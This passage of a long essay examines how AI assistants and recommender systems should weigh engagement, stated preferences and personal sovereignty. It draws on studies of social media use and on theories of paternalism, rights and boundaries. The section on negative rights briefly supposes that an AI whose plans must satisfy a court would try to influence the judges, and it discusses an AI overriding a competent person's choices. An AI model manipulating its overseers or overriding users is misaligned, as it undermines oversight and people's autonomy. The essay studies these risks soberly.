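These results depend on the strong assumptions that the reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth and that past use does not change what the person wants later. If a viewer underestimated p and kept opening an app where it was 0.9, each visit would last 19 clips on average and leave them 4 worse off. The platform would not see the sudden exit that might have alerted it.

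### Evidence from feeds and phones

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. One way to find out is to ask people about what a feed shows them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

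Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's choices were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted, but in this study the conflict was mostly about politics and was not large.

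Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by their stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed. Still, people may sincerely ask for a one-sided feed, and a platform that provided one would satisfy their stated preference without necessarily serving their interests.

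Researchers can also measure regretted use by testing whether people will try to prevent it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments.

One was a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which people cut their use, over three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. People who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This is a sign of habit, since using the apps less in one month made people want them less in the next.

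The other treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the following day. In most cases they could not immediately override it. A person who always stuck to their plans for the day would have no use for such a limit. Nobody paid the participants to set one, but 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

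Allcott and colleagues estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits because, in their model, overuse on one day strengthens the habit that leads to overuse the next. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds, and the participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements during the first months of the pandemic. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, so an app that only offered the option would probably have had less effect.

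Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the experiment five years later in *Digital addiction* and emphasised how much people differed. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. An assistant that assumed everyone was overusing social media would therefore be wrong about a large minority.

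The harm from overuse also seems smaller than one might expect from the number of minutes. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had a smaller effect on the index, which was not significant. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks. They add that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

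Data on use alone can support a much more favourable interpretation of people's choices. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, between one and five in the morning, the platform made a random group of users more likely to see a short video in which a celebrity told them to go to bed. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

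Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and updated when the campaign exposed them to more and they responded. They have good evidence for this. But they also describe the new feed as closer to users' "latent demand" and so a better match, which assumes that people who watched more had wanted more. Their outcomes measure only what people watched or what the feed contained. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the algorithm may have found clips with a higher q or clips with a higher p. Some of the extra viewing was between one and five in the morning, so the second explanation deserves at least as much attention as the first.

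### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

A chatbot can also be appealing at first without doing a person much good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The five versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and tried to befriend the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a subject to discuss, either personal problems or British politics.

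After each conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones at about the same rate. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

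Attachment grew over the same four weeks. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on this measure, and their scores rose faster. They also felt more understood, but that feeling faded. At the end of the trial, they scored almost 6 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the two diverged here, as they do in some addictions.

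Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on either. People who spent the month discussing their personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

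Moderately friendly versions had the largest effects, while the friendliest one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The typical 2025 release fell between the unmodified model and the moderately friendly version, so it was already fairly close to the point of greatest attachment.

The study classified each person by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23 percent of people, wanting rose while liking fell. The study estimates that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. Among people who also discuss personal matters with the model, the estimate is one more for every 11. These numbers may sound more alarming than they should, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a slight rise in sadness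 at the end of the week counts as much as a steep one.

The trial has other limits. Participants earned £12 an hour and talked to the model on a fixed schedule, so their attendance is weak evidence of whether they would have come back by choice. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting people spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. But on average, the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly on this measure. People who had talked to the model for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to it once, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. The model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, was also much weaker than the leading chatbots of the time. And the participants came from the general population, so the results may understate the risk to people who are already isolated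 or unwell.

The fall from 11 points to 4, measured in randomised groups with thousands of ratings, is the most important finding for learning from behaviour. It means that first impressions overstated how much people would go on enjoying a friendly model. Developers who train chatbots on users' approval mostly collect that approval in single conversations.

### Asking later, and counting some choices for more

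If behaviour in the moment is poor evidence of a person's interests, the simplest remedy is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they spent the time. Answers are scarce compared with clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to check whether engagement and satisfaction rise and fall together on a particular platform. The platform can keep learning from its behavioural data if they do, but should rely on that data less if they don't.

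In the example with p at 5/6, the viewer gains nothing on average, but a platform that compares long sessions with even longer ones could conclude that the feed serves viewers well. The model implies that among sessions of more than about 13 clips, the longer ones are more satisfying, because a very long session usually means that the viewer stayed interested. Comparing average satisfaction before and after the clips became more moreish would show the fall from 5 to 0.

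Many platforms already use surveys. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the platforms asked users about individual items. Since few people answer, the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, though attendees heard that better results are possible.

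Another approach is to ask people during the session. *Compass* (2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reflect on what they want while they scroll. It then simulates engagement with suitable videos, so that YouTube's algorithm learns from their answers as well as their behaviour. This works even if YouTube has no interest in asking. But the extension asks people when temptation is strongest, so their answers may be less considered than those they would give the next morning.

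A second fix is to give more weight to choices that take thought or effort. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought that following an account, bookmarking a post or writing a long comment was better than a quick reaction at predicting whether people would keep using a platform. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts passive behaviour, such as lingering, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want to see.

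Effort is an imperfect sign of reflection, though, because people also put effort into arguing with strangers. Several workshop participants had found that the posts people shared most were often of low quality, especially on politics and health. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts because users were likely to comment on or share them; that likelihood no longer counted as a reason to promote a political post.

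### Return visits and advance commitments

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits provide information beyond session lengths. Suppose W varies among viewers because they have different things to do with their evenings. With v at 1.5, q at 0.9 and p at 0, everyone whose time is worth less than 1.5 per clip uses the app. Raising p to 0.8 lowers that threshold to about 1.07. Average sessions would grow from 10 clips to 14 while the audience shrank, and a platform that tracked both would have reason to suspect that its content had become compulsive.

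Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments that fit this pattern. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

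Return visits are still behaviour, however, and people can return out of habit. Allcott and colleagues found that participants underestimated their own future use by about 4 percent even when reminded of their recent use, so people's considered predictions about themselves are not entirely reliable either. Kirk and colleagues' participants became keener on future AI companionship while enjoying the friendly models less, so a company that judged such a model by how many people came back would probably consider it a success.

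A third possibility is to let people make commitments in advance and have the assistant enforce them. This needs the least inference, because the viewer sets the limit. It can also help tell an enjoyable feature from an addictive one. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people use an addictive feature in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, whereas an enjoyable feature makes them want to allow themselves more time. An assistant could test autoplay this way by asking the viewer at noon whether they want it on that night.

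It is hard to decide how firm a commitment should be. If people can cancel a limit at once, as they can with most tools built into phones, it may not restrain them. If they can't cancel it at all, they may regret the limit instead, or delete the app that enforces it. Allcott and colleagues let some participants extend a limit immediately, made others wait two, five or twenty minutes, and did not let others extend it at all. The delay is meant to help because temptation may pass quickly. Someone who decides at 11:10 whether to watch at 11:12 may choose more as they would have in advance, and someone with a good reason to continue loses only two minutes. The researchers have not yet settled how long the delay should be.

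Break reminders are gentler, and the two-selves model suggests who would benefit from them. Suppose a platform replaces one clip in ten with a reminder that takes as long as a clip, has no value in itself and never tempts anyone to continue. Utility rises from 1 to about 1.3 for the viewer with p at 0.8, but falls from 5 to about 3.9 for a viewer with p at 0, because the reminders waste their time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could also treat voluntary use of reminders as evidence. If more people turn them on as sessions get longer, the extra time is probably not making them happier.

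Commitments help only people who know they have a problem and want to solve it. Someone who wrongly expects to stop after ten minutes has no reason to set a limit. An assistant could show them their own record, offer to set a limit, and leave the decision to them.

### Whether there is a true preference to recover

All these repairs treat some of a person's choices or judgements as better evidence than others. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance, which gives the same authority to the person's earlier plan. Welfare economists have argued for years about whether anything justifies this ranking.

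In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a criterion meant to avoid the question. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is also available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose the viewer, asked at noon about the coming evening, picks ten minutes of video over an hour, but at eleven at night picks the hour. The criterion ranks neither above the other. If the viewer never watches until dawn when they could stop sooner, it ranks both above watching until dawn. The criterion needs no theory of the viewer's mind, and it can still rule out some of the things an assistant might do. But it gives no guidance where the viewer's choices conflict, which is where they most need help.

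Bernheim and Rangel let an observer reduce the conflict by discarding choices the person made under a misunderstanding. If the viewer didn't know that autoplay was on, the clips that followed would not count. This exception is reasonable, but it does not cover a tired viewer who knew exactly what they were doing. Discarding that choice because the viewer was tempted would mean deciding whether to believe the self who chose or the self who later regretted it.

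Robert Sugden denies that there is any such self to believe. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise what they call preference purification, the common practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. This practice models each person as a rational agent with the real preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the errors. They object that economists assume this agent is rational and never explain what psychological processes would produce its rationality.

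Suppose the viewer had perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. At noon they might still want to sleep that evening, but when evening came they might want company or distraction. Removing their mistakes would not necessarily leave a single ranking, because a change of mind, as Rothbard insisted, need not be a mistake. If the noon plan came mostly from guilt, it might even be the worse guide to their interests.

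Hausman, who had criticised revealed preference on other grounds, disputed parts of this argument. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that purification does not require an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences are the ones the viewer would have if their attitudes were coherent, so an economist does not have to suppose that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside the viewer.

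That answers the charge of bad psychology but not the practical difficulty. The viewer could make their attitudes coherent by giving up either the late videos or the plan to stop early, so an assistant would need some further reason to prefer one to the other. As with planners and reward functions, the assistant cannot get that reason from the viewer's behaviour.

Sugden's alternative is to stop looking for people's real preferences. Collins reviews Sugden's book on this approach in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, and describes the aim as replacing the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A contractarian economist looks for arrangements that people could each agree to, and does not try to work out what would be best for them overall.

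Sugden's objection is strongest against a system that infers a true preference and acts on it without asking. It is much weaker against voluntary commitments. The people who set limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did not need an economist's theory of their inner selves to want them, and on average they were willing to give up money for them. Regret, too, can be useful evidence even if there is no inner agent. If a viewer gives the same answer at noon, after a two-minute pause at night and again the next morning, an assistant has good reason to offer them a limit. If the answers keep changing, the assistant cannot find out which one is right by asking more often.

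## Personal sovereignty as a limit on what an AI may do

When a viewer's choices conflict and an assistant cannot tell which ones reflect the viewer's interests, it can leave the decision to the viewer. Personal sovereignty is a reason to do so even when the assistant can tell, because people have the right to make their own decisions, including bad ones.

### Where the idea comes from

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". He argued that society may use force to stop someone from harming others, but not for that person's own good. *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law* quotes his conclusion that nobody may compel a person to do something because others think it "wise or even right". Mill also held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to show that leaving people alone makes them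 happier. One of his arguments was that people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who might interfere.

That argument weakens as AI systems learn more about their users. An assistant with ten years of someone's sleep records may be better than that person at predicting how they will feel tomorrow.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg modelled a person's autonomy on the sovereignty of a nation. A country does not lose its independence because its neighbours would govern it better, and on this view a person's autonomy does not depend on who knows more either. Feinberg wrote that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept", so it covers trivial matters as fully as serious ones.

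Rothbard started from self-ownership. He observed that people cannot hand over control of their own wills, since even someone who obeys a threat has decided to obey. He then argued that nobody ought to threaten violence against another self-owner. Critics object that this "ought" does not follow from the fact that people cannot give up control of their wills. Rothbard answered that ethical principles follow from human nature. On his view, a person's sphere includes their property as well as their body.

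Economists use a related term, consumers' sovereignty, for the idea that consumers decide what an economy produces by what they buy. William Hutt coined it by comparing purchases to votes. *Consumer Sovereignty* sets out the case for this arrangement, which assumes competitive markets and consumers who know their own wants and try to learn about the alternatives. Rothbard objected, in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, that producers are free too. A farmer may keep the crop whatever buyers offer, because each individual has "self-sovereignty over his person and property". Hutt's sovereignty is therefore compatible with an app that makes more of whatever people watch but gives viewers no way to turn off autoplay.

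### A bad choice that is still hers

Suppose a surgeon offers a retired teacher an operation that would almost certainly give her ten more good years. She understands the risks, believes the surgeon and agrees that she would be glad afterwards, but she turns it down because she does not want to spend a month in hospital. An AI system that maximised her welfare would still make sure she had the operation if it could, whereas one that respected her sovereignty could argue with her but would have to stop if she still refused.

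Her choice alone does not show that she dislikes hospitals more than she admits, or that the choice is best for her. If every choice were best for the person who made it, nobody could choose badly, and "interest" would just mean "choice". Even if autonomy counts as part of her welfare, her choice could still be worse for her, because ten good years might outweigh that autonomy.

### Soft and hard paternalism

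Feinberg opposed legal paternalism. *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* quotes his definition of it as the doctrine that preventing harm to the actor is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. But he accepted interference with self-harming acts that are not substantially voluntary. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, and interference with voluntary choices hard paternalism.

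Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows why soft paternalism appeals to people who dislike hard paternalism. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is rotten, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the man knows the bridge is rotten and steps on anyway, only hard paternalism would allow the bystander to stop him.

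The case for hard paternalism is that harm is just as bad for people when they inflict it on themselves. Feinberg himself recognized that it is hard to care about such harm and still find paternalism repugnant. Few people would let someone sell themselves into slavery, however willingly, and many countries require motorcycle helmets. Some defenders would allow hard paternalism only under strict conditions, such as that there is strong evidence of significant harm, that no less restrictive alternative exists, and that the person has little or no rational interest in being free to do the thing. The teacher's case might meet the first two conditions, but it would fail the third, since people have a large interest in deciding who may cut them open.

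Opponents say that hard paternalism treats competent adults like children and has no natural stopping point. The reasons for banning heroin also apply to some degree to whisky, fried food and rock climbing. This worry is more serious with an AI system, because it can intervene in thousands of small decisions that no law would cover.

Soft paternalism can also go wrong, by counting too many choices as non-voluntary. Misinformation, neurosis and clouded judgement can all make a choice non-voluntary, and most people's judgement is a little clouded late at night. Feinberg required a choice to be more fully voluntary when the act is dangerous or irreversible. That seems right, but an assistant that treats a bad choice as sufficient evidence that the choice was not voluntary is in effect practising hard paternalism. A test of competence has to assess whether the person understands the options and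 can reason about them, regardless of which one they pick.

When few people are incompetent, even a good test of competence can wrongly flag many competent people. Suppose 1,000 people are watching videos at midnight, and 50 of them are too drunk or unwell to decide for themselves. An assistant that classifies 90 percent of each group correctly will flag 45 of those 50, but it will also flag 95 of the other 950. If it overrides everyone it flags, about two-thirds of the people it overrides will be competent. Warning or questioning a competent person does much less harm than overriding them, and Mill allowed force to keep someone off an unsafe bridge only when there was no time to warn them.

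### Four ways to design for sovereignty

A designer could turn the idea into a rule in at least four ways, and each requires the AI to detect something different.

| Design | Rule | What the AI must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The person can stop any action within their own sphere | Which actions fall within the sphere, and whether the person had a real chance to object |
| Consent requirement | The AI does nothing within the sphere until the person agrees | Whether the agreement was informed and voluntary, and whether it covers this action now |
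| Ban on crossing boundaries | The AI affects the person's body and mind only through their senses and choices | Where the person ends and the world begins |
| Negative rights | The AI drops plans that would violate a listed right | How a court would judge the plan, and how likely a violation is |

A veto and a consent requirement differ when the person says nothing. An assistant that blocks the video app at 11:10 and shows a "cancel" button gives the viewer a veto. If the viewer is too tired to press the button, the block stands, just as the next clip plays unless someone stops it. Under a consent requirement, the app would stay open unless the viewer agreed to the block. Consent therefore protects people better, but the assistant has to ask more questions, and agreement given at noon may no longer apply at midnight. Phones already require a simple form of consent before an app turns on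 the camera.

### Constraints and penalties

Any of these rules can be included in a system's objective in two ways. Let B(a) be the estimated benefit of action a to the person, and let s(a) be 1 if the action overrides the person within their own sphere and 0 otherwise.

constraint: choose the a with the highest B(a), among actions with s(a) = 0

penalty: choose the a with the highest B(a) − λ s(a)

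Here λ is the penalty for overriding the person. Suppose λ is 500, doing nothing is worth 0, and the system values the teacher's ten extra years at 1,000. With the penalty, the system arranges the operation against her will, because the net score of 500 is higher than 0. Raising λ to 2,000 would protect her, but not a patient who refused an operation the system valued at 3,000. The constraint protects both, because it rules out any action that overrides them, whatever the value of B(a).

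In the off-switch game, the assistant stopped asking once it was more reliable than the viewer. Under the sovereignty constraint, a viewer with a veto keeps it even if the assistant is 99 percent sure that the viewer is wrong.

The system is rarely certain whether an action will violate someone's sovereignty. If it had to rule out every action with any chance of doing so, it could not act at all. The constraint therefore becomes q(a) ≤ ε, where q(a) is the probability that action a causes a violation and ε is a small tolerance. Even a designer who agrees with Feinberg that sovereignty is all or nothing has to choose a value for ε.

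### Negative rights and a court to interpret them

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, work out in some detail how negative rights could limit what an AI may do. Negative rights protect a person from interference, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as education. The paper describes negative rights as creating a sphere of personal autonomy that others must not violate. Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with widely accepted ones, such as the rights to life, security and property and the right not to be tortured. They leave out positive rights because it makes no sense to oblige every AI system to provide health care or pensions.

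An AI cannot apply a phrase like "security of person" directly, so the proposal counts a plan as respecting human rights if a particular court system would judge that it does. The AI learns to predict those judgments from sources including case law (the European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments), statutes and human feedback. It drops any plan whose risk of violating human rights is above a threshold. It penalises the remaining plans in proportion to the risk and severity of a violation, so it penalises a risk to someone's little finger less than an equal risk of killing them.

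The penalty for a violation is R_max / p, where R_max is the most the system could gain from its task and p is the level of risk at which it should abandon any plan. If R_max is 100 and p is 1 percent, the penalty is 10,000. A plan with a 2 percent chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 200, which is more than the system could gain from the task. A plan with a 0.5 percent chance has an expected penalty of 50 and may still go ahead. A penalty can therefore work like a constraint for risks above p, if the reward has an upper limit.

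Some tasks have no natural limit. In an example from Bajgar and Horenovsky, an owner wants as many happy descendants as possible. A designer could compress the reward so that 100 descendants score 90 and 1,000 score 99. But the owner might prefer a 25 percent chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50 percent chance of 100, and the compressed scores reverse this preference because the expected score is about 25 for the first option and 45 for the second.

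A harder problem, which Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge, is that a system whose plans must satisfy a court has a reason to influence the judges. They suggest letting the court revise its judgments later, when it has better tools and knows more about the consequences. They also suggest choosing at random whether the system carries out a plan or only describes it to a future court, so that the court would judge plans that had never affected it. They have not built any of this. In an informal test, the language model GPT-3 classified steering users towards conspiracy videos to make their clicks more predictable as a violation of freedom of thought, though Bajgar and Horenovsky say that this ability was not robust.

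Such a list protects less than Feinberg's sovereignty does, because courts weigh most rights against one another and against public interests. A human-rights court is also unlikely to hear a case about a blocked video app. The list would be more useful as a minimum standard for every AI system than as a full account of how an assistant should treat its user.

### Boundaries between a person and the world

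Rights depend on law, which varies from place to place. Some alignment researchers hope to define a person's sphere by its causal structure instead. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the state of the world into four parts. V is the inside of a living system, which Critch calls its viscera. P is the passive part of its boundary, which takes in influence from outside, as the eyes and ears do. A is the active part, through which the system acts. E is everything else, the environment. Influence should travel in one direction round the loop:

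E → P → V → A → E

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state can learn nothing more about what the inside will do next by looking outside. Critch calls a living system's boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because it has separate channels for perception and action, and approximate because real boundaries leak.

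Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. From one moment, t, to the next,

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

and an average or a maximum over time gives the total.

A doorbell causes no infiltration. It affects a woman's behaviour only through her ears, so an observer who already knew the state of her ears and brain could not predict her next movement any better by looking at the doorstep. Now suppose she would otherwise keep still, but a coin toss decides whether an outside device stimulates her arm directly. The observer can only guess whether her arm will move without seeing the device, but knows after seeing it, so the infiltration is 1 bit.

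Exfiltration is a leak in the other direction, out of the person, as when a machine reads her thoughts before she has expressed them. An assistant that infers what she wants from her actions does not cause exfiltration, however much it learns. A brain scanner would, because it bypasses her actions.

If the device were on in every history possible under the model, looking at it would give the observer no new information, so the infiltration would be zero under this definition even though the device controlled her arm. A usable rule therefore has to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

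### What Dalrymple wants from boundaries

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, makes that comparison. In a reply to comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he says that an action pierces a boundary if it makes the simplified model of a separate person less accurate in its predictions than it would have been without the action. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

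He would use these rules in a larger proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, which would confine a very capable AI and release only plans that people had verified against a list of safety conditions, including respect for boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his view that defending boundaries is much less ambitious than specifying human values. The AI would not have to know what anyone wants. But a boundary rule would not help someone with cancer, because the cancer grows inside the person's own boundary.

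The comments asked about several hard cases, and Dalrymple answered each.

| Action | Does it pierce a boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not |
| Destroying all their sources of food | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
| Giving them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
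| Offering a bad trade that an advertisement has led them to accept | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe |

He accepts that the rule needs supplements, such as goals to provide food and clean water. Without them, an AI could starve a person without crossing their boundary. Another commenter suggested extending the boundary to property, which would cover the food if the person owned it, but then the law would again determine where the boundary runs.

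### Objections to boundaries

Surgery literally crosses a person's boundary, so an overzealous protector would stop the surgeon even if the teacher changed her mind and asked for the operation. Consent is the obvious answer, and Critch's post suggests how it might fit the theory. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, neither violates the other as long as each opens according to its own decision rule. Critch has a broader idea of "boundary protocols" along these lines. Dalrymple thinks they would be better than his own version if they worked, but does not see how to fill in the mathematics.

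Persuasion is harder to handle because it arrives through the eyes and ears like any other information, and Dalrymple calls it a weak point. Under his rule, an advertisement violates the boundary only if its effect is unlike that of ordinary human contact, and he thinks ordinary advertising is already bad enough. One of his remedies is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. That might suit a system that only produces plans for experts to check, but it would rule out an assistant. Another is to ban deception, but this requires a model of what the person believes, so using boundaries would no longer avoid the need to interpret minds.

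Critics have also asked whether a Markov blanket can follow a moving body. In an example from the discussion of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a grasshopper jumps to the left. If the variables describe fixed regions of space, those that formed its boundary before the jump now describe empty air. A blanket covering everywhere it might jump would be huge and complicated. One reply is that statistical independence defines a blanket, so the blanket need not consist of fixed places. Another treats position as a property of the grasshopper, like hunger. The researcher Abram Demski once argued that agent boundaries are not Markov blankets, but he no longer endorses the argument. The difficulty therefore looks technical, though the commenter who gave the first reply called moving things tricky and did not claim a full answer.

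A more basic objection is that it is hard to explain what violates a boundary without mentioning what the thing inside it needs or would prefer. Nutrients and viruses enter a cell in similar ways, yet only the virus violates it. Likewise, a lesson and a manipulative speech change a person's mind through the same channel. One critic argued that if the boundary is narrow, an attacker could ruin someone's life without crossing it, for example by hurting the people they love. If it is wide enough to prevent that, everyone's boundaries would overlap, and the theory would amount to a rule about implied consent.

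Boundaries seem better suited to preventing killing and imprisonment than to deciding what an assistant may recommend, though the dilemma doesn't prove this. All of the video app's influence comes through the screen, so the causal definition barely helps decide which influences to allow.

### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a conflict that arises even if everyone agrees which choices belong to each person. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which either one of them or nobody will read. In Econlib's account, Prude would like nobody to read it but would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it but would rather make Prude read it.

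| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose an AI has to rank the outcomes for both of them, and gives each the final say over their own reading.

1. Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", so "nobody reads" ranks higher.
2. Lewd decides between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", so "Lewd reads" ranks higher.
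3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by unanimity "Prude reads" ranks higher.

Together these put "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Every outcome ranks below another, so the AI has no best option. Sen proved that no rule for combining preferences can handle every possible set of rankings, follow unanimous preferences and still give at least two people the final say over even one pair of outcomes each.

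The trouble comes from nosy preferences, which are about what other people do in their own spheres. Sen concluded that someone who values liberty may have to give up the unanimity principle. An assistant that followed Sen would let Lewd read the book and leave Prude alone, even though both prefer another outcome.

Robert Nozick, Allan Gibbard and others thought that Sen had misdescribed rights. A right to decide what one reads includes a right to trade it away, so Prude could agree to read the book on condition that Lewd does not, and both would consent to an outcome they prefer. Rothbard would presumably have agreed, since on his view neither reader has demonstrated a preference about the other's reading until they offer something in exchange. But someone would have to enforce the contract, and an assistant that did so by monitoring Lewd's private reading would intrude on the personal sovereignty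 it was meant to protect. More refined theories of rights do not entirely remove the conflict. Zamora Bonilla cites a 2019 proof by Hun Chung that it can return under more sophisticated assumptions, and *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is vulnerable to a version of it.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to the training of chatbots. In its example, two raters rank three possible answers about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, or that the matter is complicated. Each rater has the final say over one pair of answers, which leads to the same kind of conflict. The theorem applies mathematically, but the interpretation is doubtful because what a chatbot tells millions of people about a party is neither rater's private business.

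### Effects on other people

Few choices affect only the person who makes them. If the viewer drives a school bus at six in the morning, watching an hour of video at midnight also affects the children on the bus, so an assistant has to know about the viewer's job before it can tell whether the decision is the viewer's alone. Under Mill's principle, harm to others can justify interference, but almost anything a person does affects someone else a little. One commenter on Dalrymple's views asked how much of a toxin a person may give someone else before it violates a boundary, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide.

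Giving each person a veto over everything that affects them would be unworkable. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post, points out that any action by a powerful AI, including doing nothing, would leave at least one person among billions worse off. If everyone had such a veto, no option would remain. A workable veto has to cover only some matters, and someone has to decide which ones.

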